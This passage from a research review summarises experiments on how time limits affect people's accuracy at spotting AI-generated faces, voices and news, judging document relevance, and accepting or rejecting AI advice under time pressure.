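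Testing one generator cost about $360 with the staircase, which flashes images for a fraction of a second, and $60 with the untimed version. The staircase cost more because it needs many images to settle, so each viewer spent about an hour on it instead of ten minutes.

Very short exposures save more time when the task is simple recognition. In *Visual Intelligence through Human Interaction*, Krishna, Gordon and colleagues (2021) had workers press a key whenever a dog appeared in a rapid stream of photographs. When five workers saw each image for 100 milliseconds, 97% of the images labelled as dogs showed dogs, the same precision as when three workers each spent 1.7 seconds per image. The fast method took a tenth of the total working time. It tolerates some missed dogs, and it corrects for late key presses by modelling each worker's delay and shuffling the order of the images.

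### What better generators do to the curve

As the GANs improved, their fakes became harder to spot both at first glance and with unlimited viewing time. Zhou and colleagues tested StyleGAN at three points in its training, and the error rate without a time limit rose from 29.5% to 45.9% and then to 50.3%, at which point unlimited viewing time no longer helped.

A more recent experiment varied the exposure directly. Zhao, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Detect AI-generated faces in a glance?*, showed 38 people 112 faces for six durations between 17 milliseconds and one second. The results differed sharply by the type of fake:

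- **Stable Diffusion faces:** viewers got more than 83% right even at 17 milliseconds.
- **Face swaps:** accuracy was only about 20%, but it improved with longer exposure.
- **StyleGAN faces:** accuracy was about 7%, and longer exposure did not raise it. If anything, accuracy fell.

This study is small and stops at one second, but even ten seconds may not be enough for StyleGAN faces. *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* (Gray, Davis and colleagues, 2025) allowed up to ten seconds for each face from StyleGAN3, a later version. Ordinary viewers identified 30% to 31% of the fakes, while people with exceptional face-recognition skills identified 41%. About five minutes of training with examples of rendering faults improved both groups by similar amounts.

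*Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* tested faces at only one viewing time, 2.75 seconds. People were above chance, and the paper suggests that longer exposure may therefore add little, but a single viewing time can't establish that. Kamali and colleagues' viewers were far above chance at one second, and their accuracy on generated images still rose ten points with longer viewing.

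A newer generator isn't always harder to detect. Zhao and colleagues' viewers found faces from Stable Diffusion far easier to spot than faces from the original StyleGAN, which is older. In *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (2026), 1,664 people worked at their own pace and averaged 85.2% accuracy on a mix of real portraits and portraits from ChatGPT-4o and Imagen 3. People also set their own pace in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025), but they averaged only 54%. Slower answers were more accurate in that study but less accurate in *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026).

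The difference seems to lie in the faults each generator leaves. *Eye Tracking and AI-Generated Content*, a review of eye-tracking studies, found that detection becomes harder as visible anomalies become rarer. If a generator stops producing waxy skin but still draws slack guitar strings, accuracy falls mainly at short viewing times, and viewers can recover much of the loss by looking for longer. If it leaves no visible faults, accuracy falls at long viewing times too. StyleGAN's small faces had reached that point by 2019, while many diffusion images from 2024 had not. Nobody appears to have repeated Kamali and colleagues' experiment, with its range of display times, on generators from 2025 or 2026, so the ten-point gain may not hold for current images.

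For audio, the closest equivalent to display time is clip length. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) played 300 people a mix of real and cloned voices, in clips lasting from under one second to 53 seconds. Listeners correctly identified 67.4% of the real voices and 60.8% of the clones, and they did better on longer clips. But the researchers did not cut the same recordings to different lengths, so the longer clips may have differed in other ways. In *Warning*, an earlier study of speech deepfakes, each extra second improved performance by only 0.8%, and people who replayed clips more often did no better.

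Better voice generators may also make people doubt real recordings. Müller and Choong (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, compared 1,768 listeners with a baseline from 2021. Accuracy on fake audio was stable, but accuracy on real audio fell from 72.7% to 64.1%. d′ fell by about 0.24, and listeners became more inclined to answer "fake".

### Judging by eye and judging by reasoning

People tell real pictures from fakes largely by perception. The whole picture is visible at once, and Zhou and colleagues cite research showing that people can respond to a face in about 120 milliseconds. A written argument takes time to read, and the fact that refutes it may not be in the text. Zhou and colleagues expected a text version of their test to need much longer exposures.

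A few of Kamali and colleagues' images also had faults that viewers could spot only with outside knowledge. One showed Ukrainian servicemen with the wrong flags on their uniforms, and another showed two Japanese businessmen hugging at work, which the researchers considered culturally unlikely. Only 12 of the 218 marked-up images had such faults, and 4% of comments mentioned them. Accuracy on images levels off at 20 seconds, but we can't use that figure to estimate how long it takes to check whether an argument is right, which depends far more on outside knowledge and on following each step.

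## Experiments that set the time for judging texts and claims

An adult reading at a typical speed of 250 words a minute takes a few seconds to read a headline and 20 minutes to read a 5,000-word story. Researchers have set time limits for tasks at both ends of this range and for one in between, deciding whether a document is relevant to a search request.

### Long stories and short limits

Parrish and colleagues tested 194 online workers on QuALITY stories of about 5,000 words, mostly science fiction. Each question came with two answers, the correct one and a wrong one that had tempted earlier readers. After reading the question, workers had 90 seconds with the story and another 30 seconds to choose an answer after the text disappeared.

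In the simplest version of the task, workers had only the story. Another version added snippets, short extracts that a paid writer had chosen to support each answer. Workers could click a snippet to see it in the story. The fullest version also gave a short written argument for each answer.

| What workers saw | Accuracy | Median time used |
|---|---|---|
| Story only | 63–70% | 69 seconds |
| Story and snippets | 72–74% | 54 seconds |
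| Story, snippets and arguments | 68–72% | 57 seconds |

Accuracy is given as a range because it depended on how the researchers had picked the wrong answer. Snippets raised accuracy and saved time, presumably because workers had less searching to do. The arguments brought no further improvement. Of 91 workers surveyed afterwards, 21 said they had ignored the arguments, some after finding them too misleading.

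Before the main study, the researchers tried several time limits on a pilot group of 55 judges. The first round allowed 60 seconds. Several judges said they couldn't finish reading the arguments, so half of the questions in the second round had a 90-second limit, and accuracy rose very slightly. In the third round, half of the questions had 90 seconds and half had 120, and accuracy was, if anything, slightly lower with 120. The small gains from longer limits were largest when judges had only the story.

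Loose time limits may explain the result of raising the limit from 90 to 120 seconds, since most workers in the main study answered well before 90 seconds and few would have used another 30. They don't explain why workers did barely better with 90 seconds than with 60. The median worker with only the story took 69 seconds when allowed 90, so a 60-second limit would have cut more than half of these workers short.

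A more convincing explanation is that all three limits were much too short. In 60 seconds a person reads about 250 words, or 5% of the story, and in 120 seconds about 10%. Suppose a worker needs one particular passage, starts reading at a random place and guesses if the passage doesn't turn up. Accuracy would be 52.5% after 60 seconds and 55% after 120, a difference that a small pilot could easily miss. Parrish and colleagues considered this explanation but doubted it, because they thought an overly short limit would affect some workers more than others. But even someone who reads twice as fast would cover only a fifth of the story in 120 seconds.

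The workers were far more accurate than 55%, so they must have relied on something quicker than reading. Common sense about the question and searching the page for words from the question or the answers probably both helped. The researchers suspect that some people choose better search terms than others. Workers who did well with only the story also tended to do well when they had the arguments (correlation 0.43). Accuracy rose by about four points between a worker's early and late tasks, so practice may have mattered more than an extra half-minute.

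A keyword search takes seconds, and if the obvious words turn up nothing, another 30 seconds helps little. Accuracy on these questions therefore probably rises quickly, stays nearly level for several minutes, and rises again once readers have time to read the story properly. All three time limits in the pilot fall within the level period. QuALITY's own labels fit this pattern, since readers without a time limit could answer many questions that most readers given 45 seconds got wrong.

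In the main study, workers who took longer on average were no more accurate than the others. This comparison is between different people, so it doesn't show whether the same worker would be more accurate after spending longer.

### Judging whether a document is relevant

Search engine developers test their systems on documents that human judges have marked as relevant or irrelevant to a request. Maddalena, Basaldella and colleagues (2016) reported in *Crowdsourcing Relevance Assessments* that time limits improved such judgements, with the best results at 25 to 30 seconds per document. Maddalena's doctoral thesis, *Crowdsourcing Relevance*, describes the four experiments behind this finding.

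Online workers in the United States and India judged how relevant documents were to search requests from TREC, a long-running series of search-engine tests. They graded each document as highly relevant, relevant, marginally relevant or not relevant. Maddalena used Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, to compare the workers' majority vote with TREC's yes-or-no expert labels and with a later expert regrading on the four-grade scale. Because the four grades were equally common, a kappa of 0.50 on the four-grade scale means that the workers matched the experts on roughly 63% of documents, and 0.61 means roughly 71%.

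The experts also disagreed on some documents, so nobody could match both sets of expert labels on every document, however long they looked. Kappa between the two sets was 0.55 to 0.77, depending on how the four grades were converted to yes or no.

When workers set their own pace, the median judgement took 13 seconds, and about 80% took less than 35 seconds. Workers did not take longer to judge longer documents, which suggests they were skimming. Quality was highest for judgements that took between 5 and 25 seconds.

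Maddalena then tried limits of 30, 15, 7 and 3 seconds, after which the document disappeared but workers could still answer. For American workers, kappa was 0.43 at 30 seconds, 0.52 at 15, 0.51 at 7 and 0.39 at 3. They did almost as well at 7 seconds as at 15, but Indian workers did worse at 7 seconds (0.36) than at 15 (0.43). Everyone started with the 30-second documents and finished with the 3-second ones, so inexperience may have lowered the 30-second results.

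Another experiment removed this problem by giving each worker the same time limit throughout. It used the documents from the own-pace experiment. In the last experiment, workers had to look at each document for an exact time and could not answer early. The table shows the workers' agreement with the four-grade labels.

| Time rule | Kappa, US workers | Kappa, Indian workers |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 0.50 | 0.47 |
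| Up to 15 seconds | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Up to 30 seconds | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Exactly 30 seconds | 0.61 | 0.50 |

An ordinary time limit made almost no difference on this measure. The one large improvement came when American workers had to look for exactly 30 seconds, which set a minimum time as well as a maximum. In the own-pace experiment, a quarter of the American judgements took less than 6.6 seconds, so the improvement may have come from stopping people from answering too soon. Results at around 15 seconds were mixed. Compared with the ordinary 15-second limit, exact viewing times of 13.7 and 16.7 seconds gave a higher kappa for American workers (0.55 and 0.53) but a lower one for Indian workers (0.48 and 0.34).

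Agreement in the last experiment peaked at 25 to 30 seconds, but the fall after that could come from the smaller groups of workers at longer viewing times. The experiment used ten viewing times from 6 to 50 seconds and kept the total viewing time per document at 150 seconds, so 25 workers judged each document at 6 seconds but only three did at 50. When Maddalena compared groups of three workers at every viewing time, agreement rose until about 30 seconds and then roughly levelled off, with a slight decline.

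The individual results also rise and fall with time. American workers' kappa was 0.54 at 6 seconds, 0.46 at 10, 0.61 at 30 and 0.48 at 50. If this experiment used 40 documents, as the self-paced one did, each kappa has a standard error of about 0.10. Maddalena reports that the peaks are statistically significant, and comparing results on the same documents removes some of the noise. Even so, the evidence fits a curve that flattens somewhere between 15 and 30 seconds better than it fits a precise best time.

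### How a limit could improve judgements

A time limit can help judges, even though a judge with no limit could also stop after 30 seconds. Maddalena suggests that too much time encourages distraction and attracts lazy workers. Someone with no deadline may open another task, come back after a minute and answer from a faded memory of the document. Maddalena interprets answers that took more than 30 seconds as probable multitasking, and answers under 5 seconds as probable spam. A visible countdown may keep people's attention on the page, and an exact viewing time makes rushing pointless because the next document won't appear any sooner.

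On any of these accounts, a time limit helps because people use their time better, not because having less time improves their thinking. A limit should therefore help most with anonymous workers paid per item, and do little for judges who already pay attention. It may also do little for technical subjects. The two topics with the lowest agreement were carbon monoxide poisoning and eye damage from ultraviolet light, and Maddalena suspects that short limits suit general topics better.

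A later experiment found no such improvement, but no clear harm either. In *Time-Limits and Summaries for Faster Relevance Assessing* (2019), 60 people judged full documents or short summaries under limits of 15, 30 or 60 seconds. A 15-second limit made judging significantly faster without a significant change in quality. Replacing the documents with summaries had the same effect and, like the snippets in the story experiment, saved time without hurrying people. Participants preferred summaries with a 60-second limit to all other combinations.

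### News headlines

A headline takes only a few seconds to read, so a limit of a few seconds cuts into both reading and thinking time. In *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias*, 760 Americans judged the accuracy of 16 true and 16 false headlines in the style of Facebook posts. Half of them had six seconds per headline and lost the bonus for that headline if they were late. The others had no limit. The six-second limit was only slightly shorter than the median answer time of 6.9 seconds in a pilot without a limit.

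Accuracy was 69.6% with the six-second limit and 72.7% without it. Guessing would give 50%, so people gained about 20 of their 23 points above chance within six seconds. Similarly, people judging AI-generated images reached most of their accuracy in the first second of viewing.

Discrimination between true and false headlines, on a scale close to that of d′, fell from 1.44 without the time limit to 1.17 with it. Both groups leaned towards calling headlines false by a similar amount (−0.39 without the limit and −0.34 with it). The limit made people worse at recognising both true and false headlines, so the extra time improved their judgement and did not just make them more suspicious.

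Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2020), in *Fake news, fast and slow*, compared a quick first answer with a considered second one from the same person. People had seven seconds to judge each headline while holding a pattern of five dots in memory, which made careful thinking harder. They then saw the headline again and answered with no time limit or dots to remember. Another group answered only once, at their own pace. The main experiment, on political headlines, had 1,012 participants across the two groups.

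On the second look, people believed fewer false headlines, while their belief in true ones hardly changed. The fitted coefficients imply that the odds of accepting a false headline fell by about a third, so someone who accepted 30% of false headlines at first would accept about 23% on reflection. The same change would be particularly useful in checking AI outputs, because judges would accept fewer wrong outputs while still accepting about as many correct ones.

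The two experiments disagree about response bias. When people in Bago and colleagues' experiment answered a second time, they rejected more false headlines and accepted just as many true ones, so their discrimination improved but they also became more inclined to say "false". The six-second limit in the other experiment produced no such shift. One possible reason for the difference is Bago and colleagues' memory task, which makes it impossible to tell how much of their effect comes from time alone. Another is that people who see a headline a second time may take this as a cue to look for a mistake. Comparing the rushed answers with those of people who answered only once avoids that second problem, but the results were more mixed. The rushed answers showed more belief in false headlines but also less belief in true headlines that favoured the other political party.

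A hurried first answer can also make a later, considered answer less accurate. In a preliminary experiment with 623 people and politically neutral headlines, people who gave a quick answer first were worse at telling true from false on their second attempt than people who answered once without hurry. For political headlines, this happened only when the headline favoured the party the participant didn't support. Asking judges for a first impression before they check may therefore reduce the benefit of checking.

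In both experiments, people were more willing to believe headlines that suited their party, and this bias was about as strong in slow answers as in fast ones. Familiarity had a much larger effect. People who recognised a headline were far more likely to call it true, and this tendency was slightly stronger without the six-second limit. When most judges share such a bias, they make the same errors, and neither a few more seconds nor a majority vote will remove them.

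### News altered by an AI

Humans wrote the false headlines in those studies. *AI-supported real-time news evaluation reveals effects of time constraint on misinformation discernment* (Shevchenko, Buchanan and Reips, 2026) tested false news written by GPT-4. For two weeks in 2024, 110 students in Germany received three news items a day on their phones, each soon after a major broadcaster had published it. Each item was randomly shown as the original text of up to three sentences, a GPT-4 paraphrase or a GPT-4 version with false information added. Reading time also varied at random, and students either had seven seconds to read the item or could keep it on the screen while they answered. They always had unlimited time to answer.

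Students rated how likely each item was to be accurate, from 1 to 5. With unlimited reading time, they rated true items 1.09 points higher than false ones. With seven seconds, the difference shrank to 0.82. Almost all of the change came from false items, which students rated higher when they had less time. This pattern is closer to Bago and colleagues' results than to those of the six-second experiment.

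Students rated the paraphrases and the originals about equally accurate, so the AI's writing style doesn't seem to have given the false items away. But students with seven seconds also had to answer from memory, whereas the others could reread the item while considering the question. Part of the difference in results may therefore come from forgetting a detail, and a person checking an AI's answer usually has it in view throughout.

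The experiment shows the effect outside the laboratory. Students answered wherever they were, and the items were too new for most of them to have seen before. But the texts were short, which makes them a narrower test than most chatbot answers or computer programs, where a judge may need minutes just to find the relevant sentence or line.

### Effort and early stopping

People given more time to judge may not use it. Thinking takes effort, so a judge who expects another minute to help little may reasonably stop. Psychologists call this resource rationality, the idea that people try to make good use of limited time and attention, even if their judgements are then less accurate than they could be.

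Shirasuna, Kagawa and Honda (2024), in *Cognitive Load In Speed-Accuracy Tradeoff*, applied it to a simple visual task. People saw a grid of black and white squares and decided whether more than half were black. In a computer simulation of the task, the net benefit of thinking for t steps was

net benefit(t) = accuracy(t) − cost × t

with accuracy scaled so that its highest value is 1. Each simulated person began with a guess near 50% and adjusted it up to 150 times towards the true share of black squares. Accuracy rose quickly and then flattened. When effort was free, the highest point of the curve came at step 95 on average, although it varied widely because a nearly flat curve has no clear peak. When the total cost of effort rose steadily to 0.5 by the last step, the best stopping point came at step 23 on average. The structure is the same as in Lijo's model of checking, except that the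 price of time here is the judge's own effort.

The researchers then tested 115 people on real grids. One group could answer at once, while the other had to wait 2.5 seconds before the answer buttons appeared. On the harder grids, accuracy was 83.3% without the wait and 82.6% with it. Average irritation, on a scale from 0 to 100, rose from 20 to 37. Ratings of workload also rose, from 29 to 37, but that difference was not statistically significant. (The published averages for the waiting group are identical to two decimal places on both scales, so one of them may be a slip.)

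Accuracy probably stayed level in this experiment because there is little more to see in a grid after a second or two. Effort doesn't explain it, since the waiting group had to take the extra time and still did no better. Effort does explain why people stop when more information is still available. In the relevance experiments, by contrast, American workers seemed to do better when they had to keep looking for 30 seconds. A person who skims a document for 13 seconds has usually missed something, so compulsory viewing time can help, although people can also spend it staring at the page without reading.

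Pay gives judges another reason to stop early. Parrish and colleagues paid 15 cents per question plus 40 cents for a correct answer, or about $16.40 an hour for a worker who is right 65% of the time and takes 90 seconds per question. At that rate, a worker earns nearly 14 cents every 30 seconds. If more questions are waiting, spending another 30 seconds on the current one earns more than moving on only if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than 34 percentage points. Half a minute with a 5,000-word story rarely does that, so a longer limit would have changed little even for workers who cared only about their earnings. A larger bonus for correct answers would make extra time more worthwhile, and an experiment that varied the bonus and the time limit separately could show which one limited accuracy.

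### Results by task

The studies use different measures, so the table is a better guide to whether time helped than to how much.

| Task | Times compared | Effect of more time |
|---|---|---|
| Two-option questions about a 5,000-word story (Parrish and colleagues) | Limits of 60, 90 and 120 seconds | Almost none; slightly lower accuracy at 120 seconds than at 90 |
| Relevance of a document, answering at any point (Maddalena) | Limits of 15 and 30 seconds, or none | Almost no change in kappa on the four-grade scale |
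| Relevance of a document, exact viewing time, three judges (Maddalena) | 6 to 50 seconds | Agreement with experts rose until about 30 seconds, then levelled off |
| Relevance of a document or summary (*Time-Limits and Summaries for Faster Relevance Assessing*) | Limits of 15, 30 and 60 seconds | No significant change in quality |
| True and false headlines (*Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias*) | Limit of 6 seconds, or none | Accuracy up 3.1 points, from 69.6% to 72.7% |
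| True and false headlines (Bago and colleagues) | 7 seconds with a memory task, then no limit | Less belief in false headlines, little change for true ones |
| News with false details added by GPT-4 (Shevchenko and colleagues) | 7 seconds of reading, or no limit | Gap between ratings of true and false items up from 0.82 to 1.09 points out of 5 |
| Share of black squares in a grid (Shirasuna and colleagues) | Own pace, or a compulsory wait of 2.5 seconds | No gain (83.3% at own pace, 82.6% with the wait) |

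## Experiments where people weigh an AI's advice under time pressure

People who use an AI at work often have to decide whether to follow its recommendation. They judge accurately when they accept correct advice and reject wrong advice, and a time limit can affect the two differently.

### Two rates instead of one

Suppose a question has two possible answers and an AI recommends one of them. Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, split a person's accuracy into two parts, which in simpler notation are

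accuracy = a × A + (1 − a) × R

Here a is the share of the AI's advice that is right, A is the share of right advice the person accepts, and R is the share of wrong advice the person rejects. Someone who accepts all the advice has an accuracy of a and needs only the time it takes to click. With advice, the time–accuracy curve can therefore start at the AI's accuracy instead of at chance.

Extra time makes people more accurate overall only if they gain more from rejecting wrong advice than they lose from rejecting correct advice. If the AI is right 90% of the time, a one-point fall in the share of correct advice they accept cancels a nine-point rise in the share of wrong advice they reject.

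Psychologists have reason to expect time to matter because of anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to the first answer one sees. On one account, people move away from that answer gradually and with effort, so a deadline can stop them too soon.

### From ten seconds to twenty-five

Rastogi and colleagues studied 47 online workers, who predicted whether students would pass or fail a class from ten facts such as absences and past failures. The workers practised on 15 students and were told that the AI was 85% accurate. They then judged 36 more students while seeing the AI's prediction for each. For eight of these students, the researchers had reversed a correct prediction, so a trained worker had good reason to disagree. Each worker had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds per student, depending on the block, and could not move on early. The order of the time limits was random.

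Workers rejected 48% of the reversed predictions at 10 seconds and 67% at 25, though the true gain could be anywhere from about 2 to 27 points. They rejected about 10% of the predictions for the other 28 students at every time limit, so the extra seconds did not make them more suspicious of the AI in general. But only 58.3% of the 36 predictions that workers saw were right, so the AI's own predictions were wrong for seven of those 28 students. Even if every rejection had fallen on one of those seven, workers would have caught only about 40% of the AI's own errors, and more time did not help them catch more.

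A second experiment, with 479 people, used only the AI's own errors. People also received three facts about each student that the AI lacked. The experiment compared several ways of dividing the same total time, including one that gave 25 seconds when the AI's confidence was low and 10 seconds when it was high. In theory, this division is best if extra time never hurts on low-confidence predictions and never helps on high-confidence ones.

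| Group | Time per student when the AI was unsure | Correct when the AI was unsure and wrong | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 25 seconds | 61.8% | 61.9% |
| Advice, same time for every student | 18 seconds | 36.4% | 61.5% |
| Advice, time set at random | 10 or 25 seconds | 36.2% | 61.1% |
| Advice, more time when the AI was unsure | 25 seconds | 37.5% | 61.0% |
| The same, with the AI's confidence shown | 25 seconds | 43.8% | 61.9% |

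In this experiment, seven more seconds raised the rejection of wrong advice by about one point, compared with the seven or so expected from the first experiment. Showing people that the AI was unsure raised it by six points. Seeing wrong advice lowered accuracy far more than the extra time raised it. Given the same 25 seconds, people who saw no advice were right 24 points more often than those who saw wrong advice.

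The reversed predictions in the first experiment probably exaggerate the value of time, because they contradicted evidence the workers had learned to interpret. The cases that a real AI gets wrong often mislead people too. Working alone, people were right about only 29.8% of the students whom the AI got wrong with high confidence.

On high-confidence predictions, people with 10 seconds agreed with the AI 84% of the time, compared with 88% in the two groups that averaged about 18 seconds. The 10-second limit therefore did not make people more likely to accept the AI's advice. Rastogi and colleagues suspect the schedule made the AI look worse than it was, because people spent most of their time on its weakest predictions.

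### How advice changes the curve

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) compared decisions made with and without AI advice at more than one speed, which makes it possible to see how advice changes the curve of accuracy against time. For 20 minutes, 316 online workers chose medicines for sick aliens by applying a list of rules to each alien's symptoms. The AI recommended the best medicine in 60% of cases, an inferior but effective one in 20% and a wrong one in 20%. An inferior medicine earned half credit, so the AI alone scored 70%.

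The researchers randomly chose some workers to see a 60-second countdown for each puzzle and a clock for the whole session. These workers could take longer than 60 seconds on a puzzle. In the table, "poor advice" means a wrong or inferior medicine.

| | Seconds per puzzle, without and with timers | Score, without and with timers | Poor advice accepted, without and with timers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 86 → 44 | 66% → 51% | |
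| Advice from the start | 76 → 41 | 77% → 74% | 41% → 59% |
| Advice after a first answer | 79 → 55 | 79% → 76% | 36% → 44% |

Working about twice as fast lowered scores by 15 points without advice, but by only three with advice from the start. The advice flattened the curve, mainly by raising its low end to a little above the AI's own score. It may also have raised the ceiling, since workers without timers scored 11 points higher with advice than without it. That comparison is shaky because the unaided group was small, and even workers without timers were trying to finish as many puzzles as they could in 20 minutes.

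Although the score stayed nearly level, over-reliance, which here means accepting poor advice, rose sharply. Hurried workers who saw the advice from the start rejected only 41% of poor recommendations, down from 59%. Their scores held up partly because most of the advice was good and some of the poor advice earned half credit. They may also have accepted more of the good advice, but Swaroop and colleagues do not report that rate separately. At least some of the speed therefore came from accepting advice without enough checking. If the AI had become less accurate, the hurried workers would have been less protected from its mistakes.

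Each recommendation came with a reason, an intermediate symptom that workers could check against the rules. Advice shown from the start still saved only ten seconds per puzzle without a timer and three with one. Nobody received advice without a reason, so the experiment can't show how much the explanation changed checking time. Swaroop and colleagues also cite a study of clinical text annotation by Levy and colleagues, in which people spent more time on items with wrong AI suggestions but were still less accurate on them.

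Some workers over-relied on the AI much more than others, and those who accepted a lot of poor advice in the first ten minutes tended to do so in the next ten. Under time pressure, the less reliant half scored higher than both the AI alone and people without advice. The more reliant half scored higher than people without advice but not higher than the AI. Sorting people by how much poor advice they accept makes some difference in scores inevitable, but the pattern also held when the researchers sorted workers on the first half of the session and scored them on the second. Personality questionnaires barely predicted who would over-rely, so testing people on a few items with advice known to be wrong may be a better way to identify them.

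### Whose answer comes first

Workers who had to answer before seeing the advice accepted poor advice less often under time pressure (44%, against 59% for workers who saw the advice first), but they took 14 seconds longer per puzzle. Delaying the advice seems most useful for people who tend to over-rely on it. Another group received a random mix of no advice, early advice and late advice. Among the workers in that group who relied more on the advice, scores on hard puzzles under time pressure were 70% when it came after a first answer and 55% when it came before. This analysis was exploratory, so it needs repeating.

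Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023), in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, separated the time people had to give a first answer from the time they had to reconsider it after seeing the AI's suggestion. The effect of the time for the first answer depended on the task. People were more likely to follow the AI when they had longer to reconsider.

One explanation fits both this result and the seemingly opposite one from the alien puzzles: people under a deadline tend to keep the answer they already have. They tend to keep the AI's answer if it is on the screen from the start, but once they have committed to their own answer, they tend to keep that whether or not the advice is better.

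In an earlier experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, 159 people alternated between five-minute blocks with and without timers. When advice was given from the start, people accepted poor advice 51% of the time without timers and 56% with them, which is not a significant difference. People who had worked under a timer once stayed fast after it was removed, so experiments that put the same people through both conditions may understate the effect of hurrying. Labellers who switch from a rushed batch to a careful one may also need a reason to slow down.

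### Pathologists with a ten-second countdown

In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2024), Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues tested 28 pathology experts on a routine task, estimating the percentage of tumour cells in a tissue image. The experts judged 20 images alone, then judged them again two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, half of the images had a ten-second countdown. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), a second paper on the experiment, reports that the image blurred after three-quarters of the countdown, but the experts could still enter an estimate after time ran out.

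Working alone, experts were off by an average of 13.6 percentage points without the countdown and 15.3 with it. With the AI, they were off by 11.7 and 12.2. Advice again seems to have reduced how much the countdown increased errors, although the reduction was not statistically significant. Everyone worked with the AI second, so practice may also have contributed to the lower errors.

To count harmful advice, the researchers used a threshold of 25% tumour cells, the minimum for one type of DNA test. In 38 of the 560 assisted estimates, or about 7%, an expert moved from the correct side of the threshold to the wrong side, where the AI's estimate was. In 29 others, an expert moved from the wrong side to the correct one with the AI. These figures are shares of all estimates, not the rates at which experts accepted wrong or right advice, so they aren't comparable with the percentages from the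 alien puzzles. Some switches may also be ordinary variation, which can't be ruled out because no group of experts judged the images twice without the AI.

There were 19 harmful switches with the countdown and 19 without it. The average error in those cases was larger with the countdown (27.8 points against 19.4), but the difference could easily be due to chance because there were so few cases and the errors varied so widely.

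Time pressure did pull experts closer to the AI in general. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), a later analysis of the same data, modelled each final estimate as a weighted mix of the expert's earlier estimate and the AI's. The AI's weight rose from 0.41 without the countdown to 0.48 with it, while the weight of the expert's own estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50.

More experienced experts relied on the AI less. On a reliance scale from 0 (ignoring the AI) to 1 (adopting its estimate), each step up in experience, roughly five years, was associated with a decrease of 0.06. Only two of the 28 experts had less than five years' experience, and the analysis did not test whether experience protects people specifically when they are hurried. Experts also relied more on the AI for estimates they felt confident in, though agreeing with the AI may have made them confident.

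In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, experts gave wrong AI advice more weight when it resembled their own mistake. The weight was 0.60 when the AI's estimate was close to the expert's and wrong in the same direction, and 0.43 when the two estimates were far apart. A second opinion from an AI is therefore least useful for correcting errors that people and the AI share.

### A chatbot during a longer task

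Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, tested time limits of minutes instead of seconds. They had 393 online workers play city council members deciding whether to accept a company's offer to settle a water contamination case. The workers wrote an essay justifying their decision, using seven documents that varied in relevance, trustworthiness and point of view. Some had 10 minutes and others had 30. In a pilot without a time limit, people had taken 20 minutes on average.

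The researchers randomly assigned when participants could use a chatbot, a version of GPT-4o with the documents loaded: during the first third of the task, during the final third, throughout or not at all. They don't say as clearly whether they also randomised the time limit, so the effect of time is a little less certain than the effect of access.

After the task, participants rated each document's relevance, trustworthiness and stance on the offer. The table shows the percentage of ratings that matched the gold labels.

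| Chatbot access | All ratings, 10 minutes | All ratings, 30 minutes | Trustworthiness, 10 minutes | Trustworthiness, 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First third | 33.4% | 42.7% | 28.5% | 37.7% |
| Throughout | 34.1% | 39.5% | 28.3% | 34.0% |
| Final third | 37.5% | 45.6% | 35.6% | 39.0% |
| None | 36.9% | 45.3% | 35.3% | 44.3% |

The extra 20 minutes raised accuracy by about eight points on average across the four groups, but scores were still low. Guessing among the three main options would match about a third of the labels, although participants scored nothing for documents they had not read or for answering "I don't know".

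Chatbot access made a significant difference to ratings of trustworthiness, but not to ratings of relevance or stance. Among people given 30 minutes, those who had the chatbot throughout rated 34.0% of documents correctly for trustworthiness, compared with 44.3% for those without it. The chatbot group did no better than people who had only 10 minutes and no chatbot. Zhi and colleagues suggest that constant access drew attention away from where the information came from, but they advise caution because the effect was modest.

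The essays show more clearly that people can gain less from extra time when they get help early. Essay scores mainly counted valid arguments. With 30 minutes instead of 10, scores rose by 3.0 points for people without the chatbot and by 3.9 for those who got it at the end, but by only 0.7 for those who had it at the start and 1.2 for those who had it throughout. These last two groups had the highest averages at 10 minutes and the lowest at 30, although the differences between individual groups at 30 minutes were not significant.

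With more time, people who began alone added about two arguments that the chatbot had not given them, while people who began with the chatbot added almost none. The chatbot gave no deliberately wrong advice, so the experiment doesn't show whether time pressure makes people accept more of it.

### Extra minutes and what people do with them

More time with an AI's output may help people judge it because they have longer to look, or because they use the time to think for themselves. In *Who Thinks First?*, Su, Rimell and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these two explanations. Their 398 participants wrote an essay about the four-day working week from four source summaries. They then judged eight AI-written passages about the same sources, at their own pace and without AI help. Half of the passages contained an error.

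The groups differed in the help they had while writing:

- **No AI:** participants wrote alone.
- **Standard chatbot:** the chatbot would write text for them from the start.
- **Engage-to-Unlock:** the chatbot only gave guidance until the participant's draft contained a position and a supporting argument. It would then write text on request.
- **Time-matched:** text writing unlocked after the same delay as for someone in the Engage-to-Unlock group, whatever the participant had written by then.

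| Group | Minutes spent writing | Minutes spent judging |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 22.6 | 21.0 |
| Standard chatbot | 23.3 | 22.2 |
| Engage-to-Unlock | 28.0 | 17.4 |
| Time-matched | 27.6 | 20.3 |

The Engage-to-Unlock and time-matched groups spent almost the same time writing, but the Engage-to-Unlock group then judged the passages about three minutes faster. That group was no more accurate, and overall accuracy was between 61.6% and 66.4% in every group, with no significant differences. Across all groups, participants caught 49% of the flawed passages and, judging from the published figures, accepted between 74% and 84% of the sound ones.

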